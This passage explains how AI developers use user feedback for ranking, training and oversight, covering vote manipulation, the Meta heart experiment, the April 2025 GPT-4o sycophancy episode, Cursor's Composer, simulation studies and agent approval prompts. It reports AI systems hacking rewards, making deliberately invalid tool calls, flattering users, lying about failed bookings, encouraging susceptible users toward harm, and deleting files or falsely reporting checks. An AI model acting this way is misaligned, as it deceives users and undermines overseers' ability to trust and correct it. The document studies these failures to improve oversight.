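Requiring a login also removes anonymity. Huang and colleagues warn that this may change how users behave, so the votes may come from a different mix of people and requests. The reports lost could be the ones most valuable for oversight. Someone who asked a chatbot about an abusive partner or their immigration status may not report a dangerous answer if their name is attached to the report.

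Defenses based on a user's record work only if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same person. Once a company such as Anthropic has separated feedback from users' IDs, a thousand ratings from one person may look like ratings from a thousand people, so the company has to check for abuse before removing the IDs.

A developer can keep part of both protections by replacing the name with a random code. The developer can then see that 40 ratings came from the same source without learning whose they are. A separate organization could verify that each person gets only one code, so that the developer never receives the phone number. The conversation may still identify the user, and a determined attacker can pay other people for their codes. The developer could also accept anonymous reports of serious danger, keep them out of automatic training, and have an expert check them, so that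 a report can lead to a correction without anyone having to trust its sender.

### Looking for unusual voters

Huang and colleagues also propose a statistical test for suspicious voting. The site first estimates how ordinary people vote. It then calculates *L*, the probability that an ordinary person would have produced a particular user's votes, and converts it to a score:

*T* = −2 ln *L*

A high score means an unlikely record. To set the cutoff, the site simulates many ordinary voters and flags any user whose score falls within the top 1% of the simulated scores.

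In tests on Arena's public data, this method could detect an attacker who voted at random whenever their favored model was absent, but not one who used the public rankings to vote like everyone else. The researchers' answer was to publish slightly altered scores, so that anyone voting to match them would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong place in the ranking, which misleads honest readers.

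At the 1% threshold, most of the people flagged may be honest. Suppose a site has a million honest voters and 500 hostile ones, and the test catches all 500. It would also flag about 10,000 honest voters, so fewer than one in twenty flagged voters would be hostile. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the test assumes that all honest people share the same preferences. Someone who always prefers short answers, or who votes mainly in Welsh, may look suspicious for years.

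Fleisig and colleagues suggest a narrower check that flags voters whose choices always help the same model, since honest votes should help different models at different times. They add that manipulation remains hard to detect if a group splits the dishonest votes among its members or if a person votes dishonestly only some of the time.

A test for unusual voters can penalize someone for casting a very useful vote, such as a pharmacist who rejects a confident answer that hundreds of other users liked. Developers should set unusual ratings aside and have experts read a sample, instead of deleting them automatically.

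### Limits on one person's influence

A developer can cap the number of ratings it counts from each person without judging anyone's motives. Suppose 990 users each give two ratings and ten users each give 500. The ten supply 5,000 of the 6,980 ratings, or 72%. If the developer counts at most five from each person, the ten supply 50 of the 2,030 counted ratings, or 2.5%.

The cap also excludes work from honest enthusiasts. If an accountant carefully corrected 200 tax calculations, the developer would lose 195 of those corrections. The developer could raise the cap for people who have done well on control items, but an interested party could earn that trust first and misuse it later. A cap also doesn't stop one person from using 100 accounts, so it depends on the identity checks.

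Another option, proposed by Fleisig and colleagues, is to group similar requests, for example by language, and give the groups equal weight in the ranking. This prevents a flood of requests in one language from dominating the result. But if one group has 20 votes and another has 20,000, each vote in the small group counts a thousand times as much. A developer would therefore need to set a minimum group size, which might leave speakers of rare languages with no influence.

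Some manipulation comes from the companies that enter models rather than from voters. Fleisig and colleagues tested a ranking formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. Under this formula, the most a company could gain by entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Elections in two Pacific island states offer a rough comparison. Kiribati has used a points system similar to the ordinary formula, and Nauru uses one similar to the new formula. Political scientists have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations in both, but these seem to have worked much less well in Nauru.

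### Delay, held-out tests and rollback

A developer that trains on ratings as they arrive has no time to notice a hostile campaign, but one that waits can check the ratings first. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026 but did not count those votes until May 12. By then it had found that voters favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both. Neither bias came from hostile voting, but a site could use the same kind of delay to look for hostile votes.

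Waiting for a minimum number of votes gives less protection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. This reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the votes come from hostile participants.

Delaying the use of ratings in training makes honest users wait longer for improvements. If someone reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, two months is far too long to wait for a fix. The developer can have a person confirm the report and block the answer the same day, while the rating waits with the others before it enters training.

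Before releasing a model trained on new ratings, the developer should compare it with the old one on held-out tests, meaning questions and answers not used in training. Experts should supply the answers, because if users did, hostile ones could corrupt the test along with the training data. A model can learn one false claim and still score well on general tests. If the claim concerns one topic in 10,000, a random sample of 500 topics has only a 5% chance of including it. The developer should therefore also test the topics on which the new ratings were unusually numerous or one-sided.

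A reviewer could also check the few votes on which a ranking depends, instead of a random sample. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a method for finding these votes. It found that leaderboards for images, web design, search and longer conversations were about as fragile as Arena's. Many of the votes will turn out to be honest. Reading them also means reading people's conversations, so the consent notice has to allow for it.

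Outsiders can help with such checks if they have the data. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, after using software to remove personal details. But an attacker can also use the published votes to study how ordinary people vote.

If a hostile campaign succeeds anyway, the developer needs a way to undo the damage. For a ranking, this is fairly simple. In July 2026, Arena recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena gave no reason in the changelog and did not suggest manipulation, but a site could remove hostile votes in the same way, though it would also lose every honest vote from the excluded period.

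A trained model is harder to repair. The developer has to retrain it from a copy saved before the bad ratings were used, this time leaving them out. That requires saved copies, a record of which ratings went into each training run, and a way to find everything that came from the hostile accounts. If the developer has already removed the codes that link ratings to their sources, it may have to discard the whole batch, including the corrections that honest users wrote. To avoid this, it could keep the codes until the new model has been in use for a few months, and tell users so when they press the rating button.

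## Training models on user feedback

Training on honest ratings can also make a model worse. It reinforces whatever went with good reactions, which may be a warm tone or a confident claim rather than correct work. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training a model on users' reactions and getting behavior they didn't want.

### The training loop

The developer logs each output, the conversation that led to it and what the user did next, then uses these records to give each output a numerical reward. If reactions are rare, the developer can fit a reward model that predicts them. If nearly every output gets a reaction, a simple rule is enough, as with accepted and rejected suggestions in Cursor's Tab.

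It is also possible to learn from a user's next message without either. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model was to write each word of its answer with how likely it would have been had it already seen that message. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. With the complaint in view, the extra words become much less likely. The training signal for each word is

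ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If a word's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar answers. After training on 14,000 real conversations, one model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Most of the gains were about this size, and one of the four models got slightly worse at math and coding. The method also assumes the user is right, so if a user objects to a correct answer, the model may learn to abandon it.

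Once there is a reward, the model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most methods also keep the model close to its starting point. The developer then tests the new version on a fixed set of questions and usually runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. If the results are good, everyone gets the new version, and their reactions supply the data for the next round.

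User reactions go out of date quickly because they concern the old model's outputs, and the updated model produces different ones. The formula that Jackson and colleagues used for Tab gives a correct estimate only if the suggestions came from the model being updated. Cursor therefore releases each update and collects new reactions before making the next one, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours.

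### Meta and the heart reaction

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do on about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to earn more of these hearts. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

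To predict hearts, the team trained a small model on a million examples, chosen so that a tenth had a heart. The team counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users never react to anything. Even so, given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

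However, the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a Love reaction. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so Meta left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a much larger model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For each request, the model wrote four answers, and training favored the one with the highest weighted score. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

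| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The reward model that produces this score was trained with the Bradley–Terry method, so a difference of 0.25 means roughly that annotators would prefer the original model's answer 56% of the time.

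The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because users often leave one as they sign off. The model learned to say goodbye before the conversation had ended. One highly scored reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat. The version with the largest weight answered a user who typed gibberish with one affectionate farewell after another. This is reward hacking, or earning a high training score in a way that defeats its purpose.

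Both heart-trained versions also wrote more cheerful responses, with about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance, but it used "bye" almost three times as often as the original and had slightly more safety violations than the version with a weight of 0.3.

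### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was very sycophantic, telling users what pleased them even when it was untrue or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

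OpenAI believes the thumbs reward and other changes, including changes to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's fixed question sets had shown nothing wrong with the update, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The update also did well in the A/B test, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. These measures mostly record whether users are pleased, and the new reward had trained the model to please them. A model that had become better at pleasing people was therefore likely to do well in the test, whether or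 not its answers had improved.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known inside the company as HH, was one of many candidates. Engineers used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow the candidates down to a handful. HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had therefore used user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then to choose among the finished versions.

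The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. By both accounts, the doubts were overridden because the model had good user metrics and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have measured the problem. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

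In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". But the thumbs reward can't explain all of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can account for few of these cases.

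A less flattering model, GPT-5, followed in August. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so the pressure that had favored HH remained.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could release a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Besides the small gains in lasting edits and user satisfaction mentioned earlier, the agent's response time fell by 10.3%. For Tab, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers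 accepted about as many suggestions as before while being interrupted less often.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The agent calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when a task was likely to go badly, because a discarded example could not bring a bad reward.

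A discarded attempt had the same effect as showing no suggestion under the simplified rule for Tab, where showing nothing scores better on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below one in four. Cursor gave Tab that option on purpose, but Composer got it by accident through the way the company cleaned its data. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures, so they score no higher than a genuine attempt that fails.

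The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers want such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant it never became worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

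A single reward for a long session also gives little information about which step went wrong. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor instead inserted a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of available tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it would have with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's complaint much as Cursor used the hint.

### Rewarding the reaction instead of the result

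In all three cases, the reward depended on something the user did or the software recorded, and the model found a way to get it without doing better work. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in the reward grows. Take a user who wrongly believes that a medicine is safe with alcohol. The model can agree or correct them. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, ideal training changes the odds of agreement to

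new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × gap)

The gap is the extra reward for agreeing, and *β* measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose the gap is 1 and the model originally agrees 30% of the time. After training, it agrees 54% of the time if *β* is 1 and 76% if *β* is 2. A model that originally agrees only 1% of the time rises to about 3% and 7%, respectively. Rewarding agreement therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

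Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Selecting the best-scoring answer from a larger set made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. So training on preferences often pushes models towards the truth, but an average across prompts can hide the ones where it does the opposite.

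They conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who has a misconception will prefer the answer that confirms it. Nearly all by-product labels come from people rating answers to their own questions. An annotator who reads the question about the medicine might not share the asker's misconception.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared customers' satisfaction with a shopping assistant to the real value of what they bought. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customers, played by a language model, could not. When the model rated the service straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell. The assistant had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

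For a second assistant, the simulated customers rated the service after learning whether the product met their needs. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. In the table, value is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
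| People's rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. An A/B test based on those ratings would have slightly favored the one that misled them.

### Models that pick out susceptible users

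Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulations that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to deceive users and encourage harmful behavior. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played its users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft.

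Not all users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It also learned to do this when cues other than gullibility distinguished these users.

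The model treats the groups differently because doing so gets the most thumbs-up. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to good advice and two give one only to harmful encouragement. A model gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone good advice, two if it gives everyone harmful encouragement, and 100 if it gives each group what that group approves of. The developer would see approval rise from 98% to 100%, with nothing to suggest that the increase came from harming two people. Ratings from paid annotators are less prone to this problem because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it.

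Williams and colleagues tried two defenses. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the veto stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

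These experiments used small models that are now old, and simulated users with exaggerated tastes. The GPT-4o update has since linked real ratings to sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Sharma and colleagues found real users giving a thumbs-up to answers that confirmed their delusions. Neither shows a released model learning to single out susceptible people, but a model that flatters everyone could harm them just as badly.

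### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real programmers are trying to finish something and will object if it doesn't work, so they end up reporting each exploit.

Cursor's examples only partly support this argument. The company found that the model was asking too many clarifying questions by monitoring how often it edited code, and doesn't say that users had complained. Nor does Cursor say how the broken tool calls were discovered. The argument is stronger for ordinary failures such as a crash, which the programmer notices at once.

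*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can and can't see a failure. Small models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts accepted by a judge, a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. In a shopping task, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. An early judge mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of five models collapsed after learning from their failures. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes, but they later declined because clear verdicts were scarce.

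In a customer service task, the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A better judge would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. Kongsilp's models were tiny and the customers were simulated, so the 80% may not carry over to a commercial product. But customers of a commercial product also can't complain about a failed refund if they believe it went through.

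Cursor's reply therefore holds for a crash but not for a security hole that nobody notices for a year. Training the lease chatbot on tenants' ratings could even teach it to leave out more fees, because a summary without them is shorter and more pleasant to read.

### Adding other rewards

Meta and OpenAI both relied on other rewards to balance their users' reactions, but each new reward reduces the others' share of the total weight. When Meta raised the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total to 64% and then 54%, although its own weight never changed. OpenAI described the same effect in its explanation of the GPT-4o update.

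With a weighted sum, a high heart score can also make up for a low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A friendly goodbye would then be fine at the end of a conversation but would get no credit as a reply to gibberish. They left this for future work.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the medicine example, the penalty would be 1, equal to the gap, and the model would still agree 30% of the time. But applying the penalty requires software that can detect when the user's belief is false. If software could always do this, the developer would hardly need users' judgments about whether such beliefs are true.

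Developers may not know in advance what to penalize. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read samples of the output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. This method would probably have caught Meta's goodbyes, which are plain to anyone who reads a few hundred replies, but it wouldn't catch the missing cleaning fee unless the language model also read the lease.

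### Waiting for the outcome

Liang and colleagues' results are the best argument for asking users for feedback later, though the delay helps only if the user has learned something in the meantime. Han and colleagues want to explore retention as a signal, but retention still measures whether people like the product, and HH did well on that measure.

Waiting for outcomes makes the data stale. If an outcome takes 30 days to appear and the company releases a model every five hours, the label applies to a model that is 144 versions old. Fewer people will also respond after a delay. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a model simulate the outcome. They argue that this works even if the simulation is imperfect, because the assistant can't improve the simulated result by making the customer optimistic. But they warn that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over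 many steps. To simulate the outcome of a lease, the model would also need information about the charges in the contract.

### Testing before release

A release test adds little if it measures what training has just maximized. Meta's heart predictor can screen out a version that people would like less, but HH would have passed. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over behavior problems even when the A/B test looks good.

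Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that general tests won't be enough. A developer should also examine conversations like those the model trained on, and check separately how the model treats users who seem lonely, distressed or very trusting, since a change that affects 2% of users barely shows in an average over everyone. Human testers are still necessary because they can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. A team that thinks a model feels wrong should be able to delay the release until someone finds out why.

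### Using feedback only for monitoring

The most cautious choice is to keep users' reactions out of the reward. Developers can still use a thumbs-down to find possible problems, and the model has no training incentive to prevent it. They give up gains like Cursor's, which seem real and carry less risk where bad work soon becomes visible. That is probably worth it for questions about health, money or relationships, where a pleasing answer can be badly wrong.

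The separation is easy to lose by accident. If a company builds twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the most thumbs-up, it selects for approval even though no version was trained on approval. Shapira and colleagues showed that picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set amplifies a bias in the score, and picking the best-liked model from a larger set could do the same. The lease chatbot's developer could instead train on the labels from its expert audits and choose the version that leaves out the fewest charges.

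## Relying on users to catch harmful actions by AI agents

Users rate or edit an AI system's work after it is done, but they answer an approval prompt before the agent acts. Rejecting a harmful action can therefore both prevent the harm and provide an oversight label. This is the most direct oversight that ordinary use offers, but it depends on users paying attention.

### What the user decides, and what the log keeps

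Suppose an agent repairing the sales-tax code asks to run a command that empties a folder of old test results. The programmer has to work out what the command would do, whether the folder holds anything valuable, and whether emptying it has anything to do with sales tax. They can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and tell the software not to ask again about similar commands. The log does not record the reason for a refusal or an approval, so an approval given out of habit looks the same as a careful one.

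Many programmers choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written their own rules, mostly very broad ones, to let certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had similarly broad rules, such as one allowing anything run through Python. A Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. A developer should not count a command that ran under such a rule as an approval, because no one reviewed it.

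These users had a reason, because agents take many small steps. In Arena's Agent Mode, people give an agent a whole job, such as building a website. According to Arena's account of its method, the agents ran about 936,000 shell commands in one week. About 41% of the 128,244 sessions used the shell, so those sessions averaged roughly 18 commands each. If every command needed approval, someone with three such sessions in a day would face more than 50 prompts.

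### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users are checking the commands, because if 999 in 1,000 were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve more than 97% of them.

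Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the whole job, and the user knows better than anyone whether it is the job they wanted. But a rejection may mean only that the user prefers another approach, and rejecting a plan before the work has started wastes little work. The 39% rate is good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

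### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Measuring what users miss requires knowing in advance which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

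Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to use instead blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how many commands were caught by both the testers and the check.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
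| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the 937 stopped with the check alone.

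The testers were not working on their own projects, however, so a deleted folder would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The decline over the session is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is therefore between different people. Those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

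Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It sells long-running agents, and it says Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the automated check submit about 25% more code changes for review. A modest bias could not explain a gap between 14% and 89%, but the study covers only dangers that a stranger could recognize from the command itself.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged and which came from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. The AI agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The check may account for only part of this difference, because an AI model graded the harm and people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve commands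 by hand.

On August 14, 2026, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code does so automatically after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

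### Sixteen reviewers, and one refusal in 220

A developer might hope to make up for individual misses by showing each command to several people. If each person refuses a dangerous command with probability 0.136, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people refuses is

1 − (1 − 0.136)^*n*

It takes 16 reviewers to have a 90% chance that at least one objects, or 45 at the 5% catch rate from late in a session.

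Sixteen reviewers would also get in the way of ordinary work. If each refused 3% of safe commands, 39% of safe commands would draw at least one refusal. Reviewers' misses are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all dangerous commands look so harmless that nobody refuses them, and each reviewer refuses the other half 27.2% of the time. Each reviewer would still catch 13.6% of dangerous commands on average, but sixteen reviewers together would stop just under half, and no number of reviewers could stop more than half.

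A developer that wants to use refusals as oversight labels has another problem, which is that most refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic's figures do not include the share of prompts that are dangerous, so the base rate here is an assumption: 1 in 1,000. A million prompts would then include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which users would refuse 136. If they refuse 3% of all prompts, that makes 30,000 refusals:

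136 / 30,000 ≈ 1 / 220

Only about 1 in 220 refused commands would be dangerous. Users would approve the other 864 dangerous commands, which would make up about 1 in 1,120 of the 970,000 approvals. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing from an approval, since only 1 in 1,000 of all commands was dangerous to begin with.

The result is proportional to the assumed base rate. If 1 prompt in 100 were dangerous, about 1 refusal in 22 would mark a dangerous command; if 1 in 10,000 were, about 1 in 2,200 would. The calculation also combines the testers' catch rate with real users' refusal rate, and real users may be better or worse at spotting danger. Even so, a reviewer looking for dangerous commands would find them about 4.5 times as often among refusals as among prompts picked at random. Refusals are therefore worth sampling, but a developer that trained a model to treat each one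 as evidence of harm would be wrong about more than 99% of them.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

People who search images show a similar weakness when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. But when targets are rare, "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so people give it sooner and need more evidence to say anything else.

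A programmer is probably in a worse position to notice a dangerous command than those volunteers, who knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do. Dangerous commands come in many forms, and the programmer is concentrating on the sales tax work.

Users may miss harmful actions partly because they answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. People who had given the same answer many times in a row were pressing the key too early and noticing the mistake a moment later. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, shows that this remedy has limits. For AI agents, the remedy suggests a pause of a few seconds in which the user can cancel a command they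 have just approved.

Airport screeners face the same problem, since hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the weapon or misses it, the software then reveals that it was fictional. These planted threats are control items. They let the airport continually measure how much each screener catches, and they appear often enough that screeners keep expecting to find something.

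Experiments give some support to the idea that this sustains attention. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards. The bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, which also tends to increase false alarms.

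### Whether an AI product could plant false dangers

Anthropic's study used much the same method as threat image projection, once per tester. A product could run such tests regularly by showing the user a dangerous command in place of the real one, waiting for an answer, explaining that it was a test and then asking about the real command.

Measuring attention this way would take few tests. If a company has 1,000 programmers who each answer 50 prompts a day, making one prompt in 200 fake would produce about 250 test results a day. Keeping people alert could take many more. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's volunteers still missed 16% of the tools when one image in ten contained one. At the assumed base rate, making one prompt in ten look dangerous would take about 110 fake prompts for every 1,000 real ones, or five or six a day for each programmer.

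These tests would damage trust more than the ones at airports do. Screeners know that their employer tests them, and passengers never see the fictional bomb. A programmer, however, is in the middle of their own work. If they read that the agent is about to delete the company's database, they may stop the session, check the backups and call a colleague before the software explains that it was a test. They may also come to distrust the agent over commands it never proposed. The software would also be showing users false information where they most need it to be accurate.

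A programmer might also mistake a real danger for another test. At an airport this mistake does no harm, because the screener should stop the bag either way. Tests of approval prompts would need the same property, so that refusing is right whether the danger is real or a test, and nobody gains by guessing which it is.

Planted dangers seem acceptable when an employer runs the test and tells staff in advance, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. With individual customers, the developer should get permission first. A gentler option is a short exercise outside live work, in which users sort old commands, some of them dangerous, and then see the correct answers. This would resemble the bursts of frequent targets without interrupting a job with a false prompt. The developer should mark all test answers in its records so that nobody later mistakes them for judgments of the agent's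 own actions.

### Arena's Alignment Index

People can also find harmful actions afterwards by examining the record of what an agent did. In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. It tracks unauthorized actions, deceptive completion (a false claim to have finished) and false attribution, which Arena's help page defines as attributing to the user something that the evidence contradicts.

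GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and reported checks they had never performed.

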